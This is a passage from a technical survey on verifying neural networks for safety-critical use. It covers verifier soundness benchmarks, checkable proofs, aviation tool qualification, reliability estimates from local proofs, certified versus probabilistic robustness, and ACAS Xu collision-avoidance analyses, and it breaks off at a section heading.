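On most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers, so false proofs can go unnoticed. The vision-transformer benchmark's designers removed most cases with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received no penalties on that benchmark, but this is therefore only weak evidence that its 200 proofs are correct.

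Two benchmarks test this directly with cases whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU, the earlier benchmark built from logic puzzles, uses 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, which determines which networks have counterexamples. SoundnessBench includes cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Of its 60 cases, Vibecheck proved 14 and found counterexamples in 39, with no penalties. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but got one case wrong. PyRAT also had no penalties, but it found only 7 counterexamples and left 39 cases unresolved.

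### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make a proof as easy to check, a verifier has to record the steps of the proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible, but a program that checks its proofs can be much simpler than the verifier.

For the earlier two-neuron network with c = 2.5, such a proof would show case by case that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. When both neurons are active, for example, adding their two equations cancels x₂ and leaves 2x₁. For a larger network, the verifier records how it split the problem into cases and which multiple of each equation to add to reach a contradiction. Finding these multiples can take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The checker can use exact fractions, so its own calculations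 have no rounding errors.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to the verifier Marabou in 2022. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker was part of Marabou, and recommends a checker that has itself been proved sound. Researchers have since built one, but *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lacks support for basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks.

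PICID combines Marabou with a solver for logic problems and writes its proofs in a standard format that a separate program, Carcara, can check. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID and avoids rounding errors by using as many digits as it needs. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. In the one case where PICID gave an unsound result, the proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

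PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search. Proofs can also become very large, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to shrink them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The competition's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Even a checked proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, so engineers still have to allow for rounding in the deployed software.

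### Tool qualification in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must first qualify the tool. DO-330, the aviation standard for this, defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The required level depends on what a tool error could do and on the software's criticality level, which ranges from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure could have minor effects).

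A converter or code generator can put an error into the product, so it needs TQL-3 for level C software and TQL-4 for level D. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it needs TQL-5 at both levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B components, so TQL-5 is the relevant level for verifiers for now.

To qualify a tool at TQL-5, the manufacturer specifies what the tool must do in the project and shows that it does so. The manufacturer doesn't need records of how the developers wrote the tool, which makes qualifying a research tool feasible. Benchmarks with known answers are useful tests if they use the same layer types as the product. If an independent checker confirms every proof, the manufacturer could in principle qualify the checker instead of the much larger verifier.

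### What a reviewer should ask for

- **The verified file.** The reviewer needs a checksum for the exact file that the verifier read, and a record of every later conversion.
- **Epsilon in physical units.** The calculation should follow a change from the sensor through scaling and filtering to the network's input.
- **The rounding allowance.** It should match the number format and method of calculation on the target chip. If the proved margin is no larger than the allowance, the property is unproved for the product.
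- **A comparison on the target hardware.** Engineers should run the verified file and the product on the same inputs, including the worst points the verifier found. A difference larger than the allowance reveals an error, but small differences on these inputs prove nothing about others.
- **Evidence about the verifier.** This should include tests with known answers and either a checked proof or a second tool's result. The second tool should share as little code as possible with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library for their bounds, so a bug there could affect both.
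- **A rule for repeating the work.** A new chip, compiler or library can change the calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA requires an impact analysis after such a change, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

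## From local proofs to a probability of failure

Even if every proof applies to the deployed software, each one covers only the region around a single input. A requirement such as Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the braking system concerns the probability of failure over everything the system meets in use. One way to get from local proofs to such a probability is to weight each region by how often inputs fall in it. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* extends it to images and robots.

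### Adding up the cells

The method divides the input space into small cells and calculates

P(failure) = Σ wᵢ λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The weights wᵢ come from the operational profile. There are four steps:

1. **Choose the cells.** Each cell must be so small that all its inputs have the same correct label. Engineers measure how close examples of different classes come to each other and make the cells smaller than that.
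2. **Estimate the weights.** Kernel density estimation puts a small hump of probability on every recorded input and adds the humps together. The height of the total over a cell gives the cell's weight.
3. **Estimate the errors in each cell.** A program runs the model on random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, that label is the correct one. If the cell is empty, the program uses the label that the model itself gives most often there. A cell with examples of two classes counts as failing every time.
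4. **Add up.** The program carries the uncertainty of each estimate into the total, which gives a mean and an upper confidence bound.

Engineers can restrict the count to dangerous errors, such as reading a red traffic light as green. The formula assumes that successive inputs are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. The method's developers therefore propose counting only the frame in which an object first appears.

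A verifier can supply λᵢ in place of random sampling. If it proves that the model is correct everywhere in a cell, λᵢ is zero. If the proof covers only part of the cell, and inputs are spread evenly within it, λᵢ is at most the unproved fraction. This works well when the model has few features. With two features, a proof that reaches halfway to the cell's edges covers a quarter of the cell. But for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a proof that reaches 8/255 in a cell of radius 0.1 covers less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ of the cell, so the bound on λᵢ is practically 1.

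### The published estimates

The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a unit square into two classes. The developers divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also assessed networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without adversarial training.

| Model | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
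| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

These estimates may be too low. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error already estimates the probability that the model gets the next input wrong. For the points on a square, the cell method gives an estimate of about a quarter of the test error. The method's developers take a gap like this as a sign that the model is robust. A likelier explanation is how the method labels empty cells. It takes the model's own majority vote as the correct label, so where the model is consistently wrong, its wrong answers count as correct.

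The published confidence bound for this example, 0.4899%, also looks too tight. The developers' formula gives that figure only if the reported variance, 0.000004, is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the formula gives a bound of about 0.88%, which is still only half the test error.

Images have far too many cells to check, so the developers trained a network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the operational profile from those numbers and tested a sample of balls around reconstructed images. For photographs, the balls had a radius of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, and the sampling treated every image in a ball as equally likely. The 31.5% is therefore mostly a failure rate under heavy pixel noise. The sample also seems to include training images, since for digits it contained 70,000 balls, as many as the training and test images together. The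 adversarially trained network for photographs misclassified only 0.13% of its training images, so including them would make its estimate too low.

Ordinary training gives the better network for photographs by test error, but adversarial training does by the cell method. To choose between them, an engineer would have to know how noisy the real camera is.

The developers also tried the method on robots. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six kinds of object, such as pipes and gas canisters, because misidentifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to it. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability, but the detector's average precision on test images fell from 91.7% to 85.4%. On a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs, average precision fell after adversarial training from 98.8% to 80.1% overall, and from 99% to 52% for one-way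 signs. The developers concluded that adversarial training can make a robot less reliable when it reduces accuracy this much.

They got better support for the method from a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. Trees suit this method because their output is constant in each leaf's box. If the correct label is also constant there, λᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.

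### The unexamined share

Suppose engineers have a model with a few sensor inputs and have sorted its cells into three groups.

| Cells | Share of use | Failure probability inside | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Tested, with some errors | 9.9% | 10⁻³ | 0.000099 |
| Unexamined | 0.1% | 1 (assumed) | 0.001 |

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and 91% of it comes from the unexamined cells. Proving all the tested cells correct as well would only lower the total to 10⁻³, so to meet a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the engineers would have to shrink the unexamined share to about 0.01% of use.

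Assuming every unexamined input fails is pessimistic, but assuming a lower failure rate requires evidence. So does the claim that only 0.1% of inputs are unexamined. If 3,000 independent inputs recorded in operation all fall in examined cells, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the unexamined share is below 0.1%. For 0.01%, they need 30,000. These inputs don't need labels, because the engineers only check which cell each one falls in.

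### How little a ball covers

Proofs usually concern balls around test inputs, and such balls fill very little of the domain. With five features, each scaled to the range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1. Its volume is

0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

Covering the domain would therefore take at least 100,000 balls. At one second per proof, that is a feasible 28 hours of computation. With ten features, it would take 10¹⁰ balls and more than 300 years. Proofs around 10,000 test inputs would then cover at most a millionth of the domain.

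However, a small part of the domain's volume may contain most of the inputs the system meets, because many combinations of sensor readings never occur. Engineers can measure the share of real inputs that the proofs cover by setting aside some recorded inputs and counting how many fall inside balls that a verifier has already proved. This share may be high for a machine that repeats the same few movements, but it will be close to zero for a camera on a road, since a new scene almost never matches an old one to within 8 brightness levels at every pixel.

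For models with a few physical inputs, if-then rules give better coverage. Each rule holds over a large box of inputs, and a set of these boxes can fill the whole operational design domain. The remaining uncertainty is about the rules themselves and whether the sensor readings stay within the domain.

### Certified accuracy as a statistic

Certified accuracy summarises proofs around individual test inputs, but it isn't a proof about other inputs. It is an average over a sample, like ordinary test accuracy. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, set out what it says beyond the sample. Let V be the probability that the model classifies a random input from the operational profile correctly and a sound verifier proves it robust at ε. Then, however an attacker changes the inputs within ε,

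accuracy under attack ≥ V.

The theorem assumes that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters the correct answer. Nobody can measure V directly, but a test on 10,000 independent images estimates it to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 would therefore be correct on at least 64.6% of images under any attack of that size, provided the test images are representative of the images it is used on.

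That leaves a failure probability of up to 35%, far above the target of 10⁻⁴. Even if a verifier had certified all 10,000 images as correct, the 95% bound on the failure probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, which still misses the target. Ordinary tests on 10,000 images without an error would give the same bound. A proof covers an enormous number of inputs around one image, but it counts as one trial in this calculation. The bound from proofs also holds under attacks within ε, however, which ordinary tests can't guarantee.

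An average can also hide very weak spots. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that were easiest to push across a decision boundary, relabelled each as its runner-up class and trained certified networks on the altered data. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for relabelled ones. With a method based on interval bounds, the averages were 0.046 and 0.009. The certificates were sound, and no attack succeeded inside a certified radius. But overall robust accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, so it didn't show how weak some certificates were. Because the weak spots came from deliberate mislabelling, the experiment doesn't measure how common such spots are in normal data.

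### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Local robustness fails if a single bad input exists in the ball. Probabilistic robustness instead asks what share of random changes leave the answer alone:

PR(x, ε) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for x′ drawn at random from the ball.

The cell method uses this idea, with the correct label in place of f(x). *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to the safety of the whole system, where the aim is to keep risk below an acceptable level rather than eliminate it.

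The two measures can differ enormously. In one test from the cell-method study, a verifier could not prove a digit network robust in a ball of radius 0.3, yet the estimated probability of a misclassification in that ball was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Such an event is too rare for any computer to find by plain random sampling, so the study used multilevel splitting, which approaches it in stages. The method draws random points, keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, generates new points with margins at least as low, and repeats. Each stage reaches a region about ten times rarer, so about 18 stages reach a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The result is an estimate, not a proof, because the search can miss an isolated error with no low margins around it.

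*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the adversarial and probabilistic robustness of 229 trained models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network got 0.0% of images right under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but kept the right answer for 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels). The paper concludes that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness, and does so more than training on random noise.

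That conclusion depends on their probabilistic score, which covers only images that the network classifies correctly before any noise and so ignores the accuracy lost in adversarial training. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate share of all images that it classifies correctly under noise.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
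|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

By this measure, training on noise works best when the noise is small or moderate, and adversarial training works better only when the noise is heavy or someone is attacking.

Worst-case robustness is the right measure against an attacker, who will search for an unsafe input however rare it is. For sensor noise and other natural variation, a probability is more useful, because a requirement that allows some failures can be met even if some inputs in the ball are unsafe. Similarly, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testing does little for reliability if the adversarial examples it finds hardly ever occur in use.

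The probability is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of disturbances. Independent noise on each pixel does not resemble haze, which changes all pixels together, or a scratch on the lens, which changes the same few pixels in every frame. A network could have a probabilistic robustness of 99.99% under pixel noise and still fail whenever there is light mist. Engineers who know the range of a disturbance but not its distribution are better off with a worst-case proof, which needs only the range.

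### Does a certificate provide security?

Weighting by use no longer works when someone chooses the inputs. In the earlier example, an attacker who can steer the system into the unexamined 0.1% of cells may cause a failure every time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that worst-case proofs, which seem the natural defence, provide less protection than their name suggests.

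Their main objection is that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not whether someone has already tampered with the input. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class. They add that an attacker who sees the certified radius learns where not to search, so only trusted users should see it. A certificate in one norm may also give little protection against an attacker who works in another norm or rotates the image. They fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences, and they call this "security theater".

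Mangal and colleagues had already answered part of this. They consider a system that certifies each input as it arrives and rejects any that fails. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x into x′ and this changes the model's answer. Any sound certified radius at x′ must be smaller than the distance to x, because the model classifies x differently. So if x′ has a certified radius of r, the attacker must have altered the image by more than r. If attackers can't alter images by more than ε, and the system accepts only inputs certified at ε, then no accepted answer has been changed by an attack.

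Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant against such a limited attacker, but point out that it may still be wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can enforce the limit. Researchers usually choose a small ε so that people won't notice the change, but in a driverless car nobody compares the camera image with a clean copy, so an attacker can use a change of 20/255 or put a sticker on the sign. The limit is more credible where physics or another component enforces it, for example if a second sensor exposes any reading that is off by more than 50 m.

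Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls as a minimal requirement. A model that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand attackers with more freedom, and nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person" for a verifier. This is a good reason to want robustness, but meeting a minimal requirement doesn't make a system secure. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can exploit the rejections, which would count as misses in Pai's braking system.

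Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they believe, without having measured it, that people's overconfidence may cancel the benefit. Their technical point is stronger. A security claim needs a stated limit on the attacker and evidence that the limit holds, and the certificate provides neither.

### Comparison with statistical testing

Engineers can also estimate a failure probability without any proofs by running the model on independent inputs from the operational profile and checking the answers. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim p ≤ 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to make

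(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 29,956 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 47,400. For 10⁻⁷, the engineers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

Testing and the cell method both require representative inputs and correct labels. The cell method also assumes that each cell has one correct label, that inputs are spread evenly within it, and that the model is better than guessing in every cell. When engineers can run 30,000 labelled trials, the simpler calculation from testing is more convincing.

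Proofs become valuable when labels are expensive. Suppose a verifier has proved the model correct in cells that account for 90% of use. To keep the total failure probability below 10⁻⁴, the engineers need only show that it is below 10⁻³ in the remaining 10%. This takes 2,995 labelled trials from that 10%. They would still have to record about 30,000 inputs to collect that many, but could leave the other 27,000 unlabelled. The saving depends on the share of use that the proofs cover. With proofs for 1% of use, the engineers would still have to label about 29,700 inputs.

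Proofs also remain valid when the operational profile changes, while a test result applies only to the mix of inputs that produced it. If winter raises the share of inputs outside the proved cells from 10% to 20%, the engineers can immediately update the bound from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. But this assumes that inputs outside those cells fail no more often than before, which may well be false in snow.

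## Proving safety of the whole control loop

Engineers can also state the safety property for the whole system, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, and verify the model together with equations for how the system moves. They then don't have to work out what a proof about the model alone means for the system. Such a proof doesn't need an operational profile, because it covers every situation that the equations allow. But it holds for the real system only if the equations correctly describe how that system moves.

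### Reachable sets and certificates

In a control loop, sensors measure the state of the machine, the model chooses an action, the machine moves, and the cycle starts again. Suppose a network keeps a car in its lane. The car is x metres from the centre, the network makes a correction u(x) once a second, and wind pushes the car by up to 0.2 m either way:

next x = x + u(x) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2.

The car is unsafe when it is more than 2 m from the centre. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every x from −2 to 2,

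|x + u(x)| ≤ 0.8|x|.

Reachability analysis uses this to calculate every state the car can reach. If the car starts within 1.5 m of the centre, it is within 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.4 m a second later, then within 1.32 m, and so on, so it stays safe. For a real machine, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to calculate, so most tools calculate a larger, simpler set, as in abstract interpretation. The excess grows from step to step and can eventually cause a false alarm.

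A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the car step by step. It is a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0

A system that starts with B ≤ 0 can never reach an unsafe state. For the car, B(x) = |x| − 2 works, because a car within 2 m of the centre is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.8 m from it a second later.

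A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Without wind, V(x) = |x| has these properties. With wind, V is certain to fall only while the car is more than 1 m from the centre, so the car may never settle closer than that. Stability doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can pass through an unsafe state on its way to the target. But if every state with V below some limit is safe, a system that starts below that limit stays safe.

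For more complicated machines, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate, B or V. The verifier has to check only one step of the loop, so it can treat the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate as a single network. The annual verification competition has included a benchmark on neural safety certificates (Cersyve, which Ladner and colleagues list for 2026) and another on Lyapunov stability. If the check fails, the system may still be safe, because a different certificate might work.

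A small delay can invalidate all of these proofs. The correction u(x) = −1.8x has the verified property, because x − 1.8x = −0.8x. Suppose there is no wind, but each measurement reaches the network one second late. If the car is 1 m to the right of the centre at two measurements in a row, its next positions are 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 m and then −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6 m, which is outside the safe range. To allow for the delay, engineers have to include the old measurement in the state. To allow for a sensor error of up to e, they have to prove the one-step condition for every reading within e of the true value. These readings form a perturbation set much like those used for local robustness.

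### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in tables of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues list seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
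- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, in seconds
- the previous advisory

Each network is for one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of τ, so it takes only the five remaining variables as inputs. It has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

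Property 3 is the earlier example of an if-then rule, for an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, |θ| ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Property 8 applies to the network for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". When the intruder is behind and flying in nearly the same direction, the network must repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict":

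if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, |ψ| ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked all ten properties with their solver, Reluplex. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later used VoTE to check those properties on gradient-boosted trees that did the same job.

| Property | Networks, 2017 | Boosted trees, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
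| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 45 proved |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 36 proved, 4 counterexamples |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved |
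| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Counterexample |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout | Counterexample |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample | Proved |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | Counterexample |
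| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |

The cases that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computation in total. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable behavior that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table.

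Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani didn't have the tables, so they trained the trees on the networks' answers to two million random inputs per network. They replaced every answer that violated one of the ten properties, so the training data contained no violations. The trees were over 95% accurate, yet VoTE found counterexamples to four of the properties. A model can therefore violate a property even when all its training data satisfy it. Most checks took about a second per model, but property 8 took ten minutes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten properties "mere sanity checks", too few for a complete safety argument.

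*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the tables violate some of the properties, with properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failing on some of the five tables. This finding is weaker than it sounds. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues never applied them. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the decision diagrams leave out, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked a different version of these two properties.

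### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the networks keep aircraft apart. Their assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the own aircraft keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately. The networks issue one advisory per second. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and ends in a near collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left.

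The analysis works backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the networks really issue the advisory that leads to the near collision.
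4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

If tracing back from every group leaves no earlier states to check, a system that rounds its inputs in this way is safe. If a path leads back to a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay is harmless, they make the grid finer and try again.

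The search usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder reached a slow aircraft even though the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as θ jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

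The slow aircraft's near collision may have been caused more by the system's limited range than by the compression. The turn back into the intruder's path is more worrying, because without the system there would have been no near collision. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce total near collisions in simulations, which can hide the near collisions that the systems cause.

The ten properties didn't exclude these encounters because each concerns a single advisory and doesn't specify how far apart the aircraft must be afterwards. Property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million of its networks' input space, and even inside that region, satisfying it doesn't prevent a near collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways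 by only about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. To prevent this, the system has to turn the aircraft much earlier, which none of the ten properties ensures.

Input-output proofs can still contribute to a proof about the system if engineers combine them with the equations of motion. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes using the input regions these proofs cover as contracts in the system proof. It reports 177 regions in which ACAS Xu networks could not issue any wrong advisory, or could not issue particular wrong ones.

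Bak and Tran also proved, in 32 minutes, that no near collision can occur when the own aircraft's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the system with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer who relied on it would have to build the same rounding into the product. The original networks allowed a near collision at 964 feet per second.

Simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. In 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. The own aircraft's highest speed in any near collision was 453 feet per second across 150 million such encounters, while the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

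The near collisions are more convincing because they occur even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, so they can't be blamed on poor conditions. The proof is less convincing because it relies on the same favourable assumptions and doesn't cover a late response or an intruder that turns. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a simplified system. The analysis could allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 hours of processor time.

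### Control policies made of trees

A policy is a model that chooses an action in each state. Suppose a policy controls a robot that moves up to 0.5 m per step near a wall. We can sort the robot's states into three groups: more than 1 m from the wall, within 1 m of it, and touching it. From more than 1 m away, the robot can't reach the wall in one step. If a verifier proves that the policy never moves the robot towards the wall when it is within 1 m, the robot can never hit the wall.

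Predicate abstraction uses conditions such as "within 1 m" to sort a large or even infinite set of states into a few groups. A verifier then checks which moves between groups the policy allows. If coarse groups cause a false alarm, the tool adds conditions and tries again.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to tree ensembles, using Veritas to check the moves. Veritas accepts only boxes as sets of inputs, but descriptions of movement also need relations between variables, such as y = x + 1. The paper therefore adds trees that give an action a large penalty wherever such a relation fails, so that Veritas can't use an impossible input as evidence that the policy would choose the action.

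The trees learned to imitate neural policies for stacking blocks, transporting packages, storing aircraft parts at an Airbus factory and steering a small robot. They usually performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Some tree policies took seconds to prove safe, while the checks on the networks they imitated did not finish within a 12-hour limit. Veritas was also at least ten times faster than general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest tasks.

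In the robot task, trees that imitated an unsafe network were safe. At the last step before the wall, they rotated the robot when the network would have driven it forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. A close imitation can therefore differ from the original in the situations that matter for safety, so engineers have to verify the model they will use. The safety proof depends on a simplified description of the robot's distance sensors, which allows a range of possible readings after each move. It applies to a real robot only if the sensor readings stay within that range.

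### Falling back on a table or a second controller

A network doesn't have to be right everywhere if the system can fall back on an existing conventional design. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that Damour and colleagues designed in 2021. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft, considered only encounters with τ = 0 and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verifiers checked whether every advisory the network could issue agreed with the conventional design's lookup table. Where the verifiers couldn't confirm this, the designers stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, the software first looks for the current input among the stored boxes and runs the network only if it finds no match.

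This design makes good use of an incomplete verifier, because an inconclusive result takes some extra memory but doesn't reduce safety. The networks agreed with the table in more than 95% of cases, and the stored entries took up less than 200 kB. However, the verifiers proved only agreement with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the hybrid's does too.

Christensen and colleagues built similar hybrids for two simplified systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right at 99.65% of points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. The software rounds inputs between grid points to the nearest point, whereas Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space in between.

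The hybrids take up 4.8 MiB and 223 MiB, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for the ACAS X tables. This comparison is misleading, because the simplified systems have far fewer states. Their grids have about 2.2 million and 36 million points, so a plain list with one byte per advisory would need only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. Both lists would be smaller than the hybrids and just as accurate. (Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB.)

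Boniol and colleagues turn each ACAS Xu table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram tests one bit of the input at a time and stores identical branches only once. This reduces each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB and gives exactly the same advisory for every stored state. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it faces several intruders. Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advisory as the tables in at least 92% of the states that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that did.

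A second controller can also serve as the fallback. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each propose a route. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects a plan. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Safety then depends on the backup planner and on the monitor, which must predict the paths accurately and switch while the backup can still prevent a collision. If engineers have a barrier certificate B for the backup, they can allow the network's next action only if it keeps B at or below zero.

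### Why cameras remain hard

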